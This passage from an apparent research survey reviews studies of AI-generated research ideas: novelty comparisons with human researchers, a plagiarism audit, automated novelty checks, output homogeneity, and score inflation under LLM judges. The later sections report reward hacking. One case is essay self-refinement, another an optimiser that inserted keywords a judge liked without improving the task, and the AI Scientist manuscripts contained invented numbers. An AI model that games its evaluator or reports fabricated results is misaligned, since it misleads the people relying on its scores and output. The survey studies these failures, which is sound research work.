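Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists, mainly in biology and medicine, to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. No model judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. This is a demanding test because each hypothesis had only one human rater and the scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own.

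### Objections to the result

Si and colleagues accept that the human writers probably submitted typical ideas rather than their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. To address this, the researchers planned to compare AI ideas with papers accepted at a major NLP conference later in 2024. They stored the AI ideas in advance so that the agent could not have seen the papers.

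*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the agent sampled many ideas while each person contributed one, so the study compares two whole processes. That comparison is fair for someone deciding how to get ideas, since a model can easily generate thousands of drafts, but it is weaker evidence that a model is more creative than a researcher. Still, selecting from many drafts probably does not explain the whole gap, because the judge that chose the AI ideas barely agreed with the reviewers. Removing duplicates may have helped more, since it reduced repetition of the ideas the model produced most often.

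Random disagreement among reviewers makes a real difference in scores harder to detect, but would not normally create a consistent one. This weakens the objection that the reviewers disagreed too much for their scores to mean anything, although Si and colleagues agree that judging ideas without results is subjective. Shared taste is a more serious concern. If most reviewers find unfamiliar names and elaborate methods novel, averaging more reviews will not correct for it. The reviewers could also have missed earlier work, a possibility that another research group later examined in a plagiarism audit.

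The team addressed the problem of subjectivity mainly by having researchers carry out the ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports that human ideas then scored higher on many measures.

The study covers only prompting research. Si and colleagues say that the same study design could be used in other fields but might give different results. Prompting may suit a language model unusually well because a new method can be little more than a new sequence of instructions, with no equipment or materials to get wrong.

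### Later comparisons

Later blind comparisons have not consistently found the same AI advantage. They differ in which people the AI was compared with and how much time those people had.

The most favourable result for AI came from a small study in psychology. Eymann, Lachmann and Czernochowski (2025), in *When ChatGPT Writes Your Research Proposal*, asked ten graduate students and ChatGPT-4 to design an experiment on whether diet or personality explains students' taste in music. Two experienced psychologists gave ChatGPT a median score of 129 out of 130 and the students 105. They rated ChatGPT's procedures as logical, although one procedure included blood samples that were never used and another depended on participants not noticing which vegetable they were eating. The students proposed a wider range of methods. They were not yet established researchers, so the study provides little evidence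 about how ChatGPT compares with experts.

*Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2026) used a newer model and more senior judges. Seven experienced PhD students and two OpenAI models worked from the same papers and concepts to write ideas for six research group leaders, mostly in physics, who rated how interesting each idea was from 1 to 5. Human ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and GPT-5.2's 2.58, and the differences were not significant. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, while the models could draw on their training. The study measured interest, not novelty, so it does not contradict the 2024 result.

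Studies that take the human ideas from real papers have favoured people. Sinhahajari and colleagues had experts compare research questions from GPT-5.5 with the questions behind real papers, again without telling them the source. The experts found that many of the model's questions looked like gaps in the literature but were less original and more obvious than the papers' questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, in which eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals from six language models and 96 papers from 2026, all on computing topics. The scores below are out of 100.

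| Quality | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The AI proposals came closest to the published papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. In the 2024 study, by contrast, reviewers had expected the AI ideas to work about as well as the human ones. Part of the difference is probably that a published paper is a much higher standard than an idea that took someone 5.5 hours. The comparison was also less blind than intended, because reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers.

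The models varied widely, and most were small or inexpensive by 2026 standards. Proposals from the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not on feasibility or expected success. Each model's scores are uncertain because they are based on only 16 proposals.

Zhong and colleagues also separated the AI proposals that resembled a 2026 paper from those that did not. Reviewers gave the first group 54.2 for expected success and the second 46.6, which suggests that the unmatched proposals were not generally good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

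## Whether ideas judged new are new, 2025 to 2026

The reviewers in the 2024 study had only about half an hour for each proposal, so they could easily have missed an earlier paper with the same method. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that the ideas in AI-generated research documents came from existing work, and to try to find the source.

### The plagiarism audit

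The audit covered 50 documents. Thirty-six came from the agent that Si and colleagues built, which tells the model not to copy the papers it retrieves. Twelve experts each read three of these, picking the ones closest to their own research. The other 14 were examples from the papers by Si and colleagues and by the developers of the AI Scientist. Experts often spent more than an hour on one document.

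They scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the method was completely new, a 4 that a significant part of it came from existing work, and a 5 that it matched existing work step for step. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source paper's authors whether they agreed.

The experts gave 18 documents (36%) a 4 or a 5. The source papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all documents), and the other six remained unverified. Only two documents scored 1.

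The fictional proposal on clinical trial summaries and its real 2023 precedent, chain-of-verification, illustrate what a step-by-step match looks like.

| Fictional proposal | Chain-of-verification |
|---|---|
| A model summarises a trial report | A model drafts an answer |
| It turns each number in the summary into a question | It writes questions that test the draft |
| It answers them from the report, with the summary hidden | It answers them with the draft hidden |
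| It corrects the numbers that do not match | It corrects the draft |

An expert who knew the 2023 method would probably give this proposal a 5, or perhaps a 4 because the answers come from a document instead of the model's memory. But the two descriptions share few words, and one is about medicine, so the match is easy to miss.

Automated detectors also struggle to identify copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had a GPT-4o agent write 480 proposals, each deliberately copied from one existing paper. They then tested two language models, with and without a Semantic Scholar search, along with the literature search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin. None was accurate enough to rely on unless it was given the source paper. Finding the source was a bigger obstacle than recognising the match.

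A clean result from a text checker is therefore weak evidence of originality. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes AI agents that build on one another's research, responded to the audit by running the abstracts of its best papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found nothing. But an AI search tool found work related to one of the methods, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, including an earlier technique called Divergent CoT.

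### Objections to the 24% figure

A reviewer for ACL, the conference that published the audit, pointed out that it included no human proposals. In reply, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model search peer reviews of human papers from four conferences for complaints that amounted to a 4 or 5 on their scale. It found such complaints for about 33 of 990 papers overall, with rates at individual conferences ranging from 0.8% to 6.3%.

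This comparison is poor because the conference reviewers were doing ordinary reviews. Nobody had told them to assume plagiarism or given them a reason to spend an hour looking for it. A better control would be the 49 human proposals from the 2024 study, which have the same format and topics as most of the AI documents. The human rate is unknown until someone audits those proposals the same way. It could be well above 6%, since people also reinvent methods they have not read about.

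Reviewers also worried that experts who expect plagiarism will find it. Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to looking for bugs in a program, where someone who assumes there are bugs will catch more, and others can then confirm each one. But whether two methods are similar is more a matter of opinion than whether a program has a bug. The people who confirmed the matches had also written the source papers, and they may be quick to see their own work in someone else's.

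The sample was also small and uneven. Finding 12 confirmed cases out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37% from sampling error alone. Gupta personally assessed ten of the published examples and initially scored six 4 or higher. If all six kept those scores after the source authors replied, the rate among the other documents was 6 of 40, or 15%.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call these overlaps plagiarism. The AI Scientist's developers replied that many of them were missing citations of a kind that human authors often omit too. Byeongjun Park, a researcher whose methods one AI-generated manuscript closely resembled, did not think the two were similar enough to count as plagiarism. The audit cannot show whether a model reproduced a paper from its training data or arrived at the same method independently. The difference matters for assigning blame, but the idea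 is not new in either case.

The audit is good evidence that ordinary expert review misses a substantial amount of borrowing. It does not show that language models borrow more than people do, so it weakens the 2024 novelty result but does not overturn it.

### Testing the AI Scientist's literature search

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the AI Scientist themselves. They gave it the goal of reducing the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied two seed ideas, neither of them new. The system, using GPT-4o, generated ten more and labelled all 12 novel.

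At least four of the 12 ideas were already known. One was micro-batching, which splits each batch of training data into smaller pieces and processes them in turn. Another was a seed idea called e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by training it several times, each time holding back a different part of the data for testing. The e-fold version saves energy by choosing the number of repetitions as it goes.

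Semantic Scholar, the database the system searches, had papers that used the exact name "e-fold cross-validation", but the system's manuscript on the idea cited none of them. A search for that name would have found them, so different wording cannot explain the failure. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on matching keywords without reading the literature more deeply.

The system rejected some ideas in earlier tests, and some of the ten generated ideas may have been new to recommender systems research. Beel and colleagues tested only one topic, one dataset and one language model. A different model might have searched better, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also judged nearly all of its ideas novel in the developers' own experiments.

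The rest of the process was unreliable too. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, which cited a median of five papers each. Four of these manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The automated reviewer rejected all seven, but it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed that the system could produce a complete manuscript for about $6 and three and a half hours of human work.

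### How automated novelty checks work

Every automated check has to find the relevant earlier work and then decide whether it contains the idea. If the search finds the right paper with probability s, and the judge then recognises the match with probability j, the check catches s × j of old ideas. For example, with s = 0.6 and j = 0.8, it catches 48%.

Suppose 24 of 100 ideas are heavily borrowed, and the check catches half of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the new ones. It then passes 12 borrowed ideas and about 68 new ones. All of these are labeled "novel", but 15% are still borrowed, down from 24% before the check.

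The simplest checks, which search for keywords or count shared words, are fast but miss ideas that earlier papers describe in different terms. A search for "hidden-summary checking" would not find chain-of-verification. If the program treats an empty search as evidence of novelty, an old method can pass under a new name.

SciMON and many later systems instead compare vectors that represent meaning. These can match "doctor" with "physician", but *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) points out that they still miss paraphrased versions of an idea. A vector for a whole abstract mixes the topic, the method and the writing style, so two papers on clinical summaries may have similar vectors even if their methods differ, while two papers that use the same method in medicine and in web search may have very different ones. Any fixed similarity threshold will therefore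 reject some new ideas and let through some old ones.

More recent systems break an idea into separate claims and check each one. *OpenNovelty* (2026) compares claims with the full text of retrieved papers and links every judgement to its evidence. *NoveltyScope* (2026) extracts a paper's main task and up to two claimed contributions, searches for each separately, and checks that the passages it quotes appear in the source. For the trial summaries, it could search for "answering verification questions without seeing the draft" without mentioning medicine, which would make it much more likely to find the 2023 method.

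This makes a verdict easier for a person to check, but it cannot reveal a paper that the search missed. *NoveltyScope* searches a fixed local collection, so it cannot find papers outside it. Dividing an idea into claims also doesn't settle how to judge the whole idea, since a combination of old claims can be new. For example, a check that rejected ideas made entirely of published facts would have rejected Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis.

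Searching helps when the earlier paper is easy to find, as Co-Scientist's much lower novelty scores for published ideas showed. But a more elaborate check is not always more accurate. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes an automated novelty score whose correlation with expert ratings of 93 ideas was 0.384, almost the same as GPT-5 Mini's 0.385.

### A benchmark for judging novelty

RINoBench, the benchmark in *Is this Idea Novel?*, is the largest of these tests. It gives the model the relevant papers instead of having it search for them, so it measures only how well the model decides whether those papers contain the idea.

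The ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. A language model rewrote each paper as a short proposal with a problem, an objective and an approach. The correct novelty score, from 1 to 5, is based on the average of the conference reviewers' scores. The dataset excludes papers whose reviewers' scores differed by more than one point. The model being tested receives the proposal and the titles and abstracts of an average of 25 papers cited by the original, then gives a score and a written reason.

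The main measure is F1, which combines two quantities for each possible score. For a score of 2, precision P is the share of the model's 2s that are correct, and recall R is the share of true 2s that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The benchmark averages F1 over the five scores and reports it out of 100. GPT-5 did best of the seven models, with 17.2. A score of 1 means that everything in the idea already exists. Of the 15 test ideas that deserved a 1, no model identified any. The models mostly answered 3 or 4.

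The published distribution of scores makes it possible to work out what simpler strategies would achieve on the 277 test ideas.

| Strategy | F1, averaged over scores | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Guessing at random | about 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |

GPT-5 did slightly worse than random guessing on F1, and its average error was slightly larger than that of always answering 3. Its errors were much smaller than those of random guessing, but avoiding extreme scores is enough to achieve that.

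GPT-5's written reasons, by contrast, covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and GPT-5 invented very little. It could evidently list the similarities and differences but could not judge their importance the way the reviewers had.

Part of the gap may come from the benchmark. ICLR asked reviewers to score "novelty and significance" together, so a new but unimportant idea could receive a low score. The reviewers also read the full papers, while the models received only short summaries. The related papers come from each submission's citations, so an important precedent it did not cite would be absent.

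Checking claims separately has not solved the problem either. On 50 RINoBench ideas, ten at each score from 1 to 5, *NoveltyScope* reduced Gemini's average error from 1.48 to 1.26 points and Qwen3's from 1.22 to 1.16. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.20.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

All these checks compare an idea with published papers, so they do not show whether the same model has proposed it many times or whether other models are proposing it too. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas were distinct, but all the ideas came from one model. Using several models might produce more variety.

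Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with ordinary chatbot requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, from a collection of about 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers. They tested more than 70 language models and report 25 in detail. Each model gave 50 responses to each request, under settings that allowed a good deal of randomness.

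They converted the responses into vectors and calculated the average similarity between all pairs. For n responses with vectors v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>n</sub>, this is

average similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ<sub>i<j</sub> cos(v<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>)

In 79% of cases, one model's fifty responses to a request had an average pairwise similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Models from different companies also shared phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with "bold, eye-catching" designs.

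Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

Model judges may make this worse. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many responses and found that model judges agreed less with people when the responses were similar in quality. If a judge consistently prefers one of several equally good answers, best-of-n selection will keep returning that answer.

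### How similar is too similar?

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the similarity figures are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of responses as a reference, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. But these pairs usually answer different requests, so they have almost nothing in common, while two answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ.

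Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than these pairs, but by much less than when compared with random pairs.

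The best-known example from the original study is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 of the original responses and found that 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. This contradicts the description of two groups, but the answers still varied little.

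A count of different ideas can hide this kind of concentration. A better measure is the effective number of ideas, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of responses that use idea i:

effective number = exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>)

If five ideas are equally common, the result is 5. If one idea has 80% of the responses and the other four have 5% each, the result is about 2.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request helped somewhat. Asking the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery made the vectors much more spread out, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Some of the added variety was probably in the wording rather than the ideas.

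Neither group has a human comparison, which is the largest gap in the evidence. People have described time as a river since antiquity, so a hundred human writers might well favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of those they received.

### New ideas and varied ideas

A set of ideas can be new to the literature without being varied. If ten laboratories ask ten agents how to correct trial summaries and all ten agents suggest the same unpublished method, each proposal would pass a perfect novelty check, but the set contains only one idea. Ten different textbook methods would be varied but not new.

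In Tang and Yang's comparison, agents' ideas were closer to their starting papers and to one another than human papers were. The difference in closeness to starting papers was significant in all twelve scientific fields they studied.

Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles and abstracts of AI-generated research proposals with those of human papers on the same topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 81% as spread out as the human ones, and GPT-4o's were 72%. A classifier could tell Claude's from the human ones 98.6% of the time.

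Zhong and colleagues used a model judge, rather than vectors, to make the final judgement. They split each proposal into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The judge then checked which of these a proposal shared with its closest neighbours, giving more weight to matches that are rare among human papers. A score of 100 means that no proposal shares anything with its neighbours. The table gives the scores for two of the six models and for human papers published in 2026.

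| Source of the ideas | Machine-learning systems | Code generation | World models | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 85.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 87.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, free choice | 34.9 | 42.7 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, assigned topics | 71.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, free choice | 16.9 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, assigned topics | 53.3 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 63.3 |

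In the free-choice version, every agent received the same description of the field and chose its own problem. In the other version, each agent started with an assigned topic and could see what other agents had proposed. The newer Gemini model repeated itself far more than Llama, so a newer model does not necessarily produce more varied ideas.

The free-choice comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because human researchers do not all start from the same instructions and they differ in training, equipment and interests. Assigning topics partly makes up for this. It removed more than half of the gap between each model and the human papers in most fields, but the models' proposals still overlapped more than the human papers did in all four fields.

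## How revision can serve the judge instead of the idea

An idea can get a high score because it is good or because the judge has overrated it. A feedback loop that keeps the highest-scoring ideas, or rewrites ideas to raise their scores, favours both good ideas and overrated ones. Over-optimisation begins when further gains in the score no longer come with gains in quality. Some of the problem appears even without revision, when ideas are only selected by a noisy judge's scores.

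### Quality plus error

Suppose every idea has a true quality Q, and the judge's score S adds an error E that has nothing to do with the quality:

S = Q + E

Let Q and E both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 ideas scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. How much of that is quality depends on how much each part varies:

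expected quality = S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the winning score is quality and half is error. The winner's expected quality is about 1.8.

The winning idea's score tends to overstate its quality, but picking the winner is still much better than picking at random. In this model, generating more ideas widens the gap between score and quality, but it also keeps raising the winner's expected quality, which reaches 2.7 with 10,000 ideas.

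The judge's errors lower the quality of ideas only if they follow certain patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a uniformly generous judge would do no harm, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A rare, large error is more dangerous, such as when the judge adds ten points to one idea in 1,000 because of something unrelated to the idea's quality.

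| Ideas generated | Best score, ordinary errors | Its quality | Best score, with the rare error | Its quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

Among 100 ideas, the judge's rare error usually does not occur. Among 1,000, it occurs at least once about 63% of the time, and an idea overrated this way almost always wins. The best score nearly doubles, but the winning idea's quality drops from 1.6 to 1.0. Among 10,000 ideas, about ten are overrated, and the judge can pick the best of those, so quality recovers slightly.

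*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), named after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, proves a more general version. The proof assumes that errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve, and that extremely good ideas are rarer than extremely large errors. As the score needed for acceptance rises, the expected quality of the accepted ideas falls back to the average of all ideas, because an enormous score is almost always the result of an enormous error. Best-of-n selection has some protection, because n limits how extreme a score it can find. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n selection avoids the most severe collapse for one family of heavy-tailed scores.

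### The formulas of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls as a system optimises against a judge. Their judges were reward models, language models trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored those answers.

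To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the generator had moved from where it started. If π<sub>0</sub>(y) is the original probability of an output y and π(y) is its probability after optimisation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log [π(y) / π<sub>0</sub>(y)]

It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100. With d = √KL, the true score R, measured relative to the original generator, followed these curves:

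- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning trains the generator to increase its reward. In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β describes how strongly the losses build up, but their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which more selection makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

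Random error alone could not produce the peak, as explained above. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a judge may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable for longer.

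The experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, and later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the judge. In their experiments, the best achievable gain grew in line with √(log M). They tested from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and this 500-fold increase raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

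Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used general chatbot prompts and judges trained on preferences. Most ideation systems instead prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge, so the formulas suggest the general pattern of the risk but not how many rounds of revision are safe.

### What comments give away

Selection can pick an overrated idea only if one happens to be among the drafts. In the example above, only one idea in 1,000 contained the feature that the judge overrated. But if a critic's feedback includes a suggestion to add that feature, the next draft will probably have it. Revision can therefore produce overrated ideas in one or two rounds, without thousands of drafts. It can also produce text that the generator would almost never have written unprompted.

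But useful comments work the same way. In the trial-summary example, the comment that a model may confirm its own mistakes led to a better method. A comment that the proposal lacks theoretical depth might lead only to a paragraph about information theory, with the method unchanged. Both revisions could raise the score by the same amount.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to improve its results. One of the judges gave a lot of weight to certain keywords in the model's explanations, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate containing them. According to Wahi, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change. A bad instruction in a prompt also does more damage than one bad revision,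 because it applies to every later output.

### Self-refinement of essays

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's scores with people's over successive revisions of an essay. They had the model revise 23 personal essays from college applications five times each. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. Both prompts included a marking guide covering grammar and punctuation, development of ideas, vivid detail, and the writer's voice.

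For comparison, the researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each version using the same guide, and nobody graded two versions from the same series of revisions.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the model's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high while the human scores dropped in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the guide on which both sets of scores kept improving. On the other parts, human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined.

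Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each version without the earlier drafts and comments. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so the essays alone were not enough to inflate its scores. Much of the inflation seems to have come from grading mid-conversation, when the judge could see its own advice and the author's response to it.

The amount of shared history also mattered. Across versions of the experiment, the author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the guide in the same way. This explanation is tentative because each version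 used only 23 essays and they did not test two different models as author and judge.

GPT-4 did better. Its scores were still too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores later rose again. An early plateau is therefore not inevitable, and a stronger model may keep finding real improvements.

### Measured biases

A generator can benefit from a judge's bias without any information about it. If a judge favors longer text, drafts that happen to be longer will win more often, and revisions that add material will look like progress.

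Many ideation systems use the same model to generate and judge ideas, so the judge may favour its own writing. This bias is difficult to measure because a strong model may choose its own answer when that answer really is better. To control for this, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They tested 20 models on everyday questions and found that a model could favour its own answers or mark them down, and that more capable models were not reliably fairer.

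The evidence on research papers is mixed. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model review 100 human papers and model-written papers on the same topics. The model-written papers scored higher in 66% of comparisons and lower in 26%, although the system that wrote them had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Human reviewers did not share this preference. Li and colleagues attribute it partly to writing style, because the model reviewers favoured concise prose with a varied and complex vocabulary. The model reviewers also kept giving low scores to papers that discussed matters such as risk and fairness.

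*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found no such favouritism. Its model reviewers were more lenient than human reviewers toward all papers, but no more lenient toward those written with a model's help. The difference may be because a model assisted with these papers rather than writing them entirely.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested length and formatting separately. For length, the judges compared an answer with an expanded version that should have tied with it. For formatting, they compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The figures below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

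| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average. The order of the answers, which strongly affected older judges, made almost no difference in this study (0.04 or less). Newer judges are not clearly better than the ones in this study, which are now at least a generation old. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), changes that should not matter, such as order, length or tone, altered 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the median 2026 judge, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

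Bias toward technical wording probably matters most for research ideas, but there is less evidence about it than about other biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a test that rewrites an answer to remove the jargon, or to make it sound broad by naming many topics without explaining any. The same test on research proposals could show how much their scores depend on names like SciMON's "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks".

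Even when a critic's comments are fair, the problems it raises can steer revision. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared LLM and human reviews of 300 conference submissions. The LLM reviews criticized missing comparisons with other methods more often than the human reviews did, and computing costs less often. A generator that follows the LLM comments will tend to add experiments, with less pressure to limit computing costs. The LLM scores also covered a narrower range and did not separate the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. A revision loop needs to make a similar distinction among good ideas when it picks a single winner.

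### Evidence from research ideas

The most direct evidence comes from Yang and Shi (2026). *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* uses two published tables of machine-learning results, one for a family of small neural networks and one for 30,000 settings of a simple network. A hypothesis might be that a certain change to a network helps less when another connection is missing. Because the tables already contain the results needed to test such claims, a program can check exactly whether each one is true.

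They then had Claude Opus 5.5 revise the instructions and steps around a generator to raise the novelty and quality ratings given by a judge, also Opus 5.5. The ratings rose on both tables and with all three generators, but the share of claims that were true fell by between 46% and 68%.

The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true. The ban explains only part of the drop. On the second table, only 35% to 43% of the new claims were true, compared with 80% to 96% of claims of the same kind from a single plain prompt. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in a system that avoids obvious claims, but this loss was large.

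This was a single optimisation run, and the claims were much narrower than a research proposal. The loop revised the generator's instructions rather than individual ideas. Even so, it is a clear example of a judge's ratings moving in the opposite direction from the truth of the claims.

The same study got a more encouraging result from another run, in which the optimiser's target was the number of true claims that other models had rated unlikely. The resulting system drafts 30 claims, then keeps ten that the generator rates as true but predicts other models will doubt. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the first table, the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. The number of true claims per set of ten, minus the number a panel of other models predicted, rose by 1.77. A few repeated claims account for much of this gain, and Yang and Shi tested the complete system with only one generator on one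 table. The result still suggests that selection without outside feedback can help if its designers measured it against the truth during development.

Full research ideas have no answer key, but researchers can check whether a judge is consistent. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six model judges on pairs of ideas. Each pair contained one idea from a highly rated conference paper that reviewers had praised as original and one generated by a single prompt to an older model. One version of the prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Deleting the remark about reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%.

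The same instability affects comparisons between ideation systems. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, changing the judge's prompt flipped a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. An apparent gain from revision could easily be smaller than that shift.

*HindSight* (2026) compared model judges' ratings of ideas with whether the ideas matched later papers. Matching correlated negatively with judged novelty (−0.29) and positively with judged feasibility (+0.25). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because an original idea is less likely to match a later paper even if it is good. They do suggest that raising a judge's novelty score will not help a system anticipate what researchers will do next.

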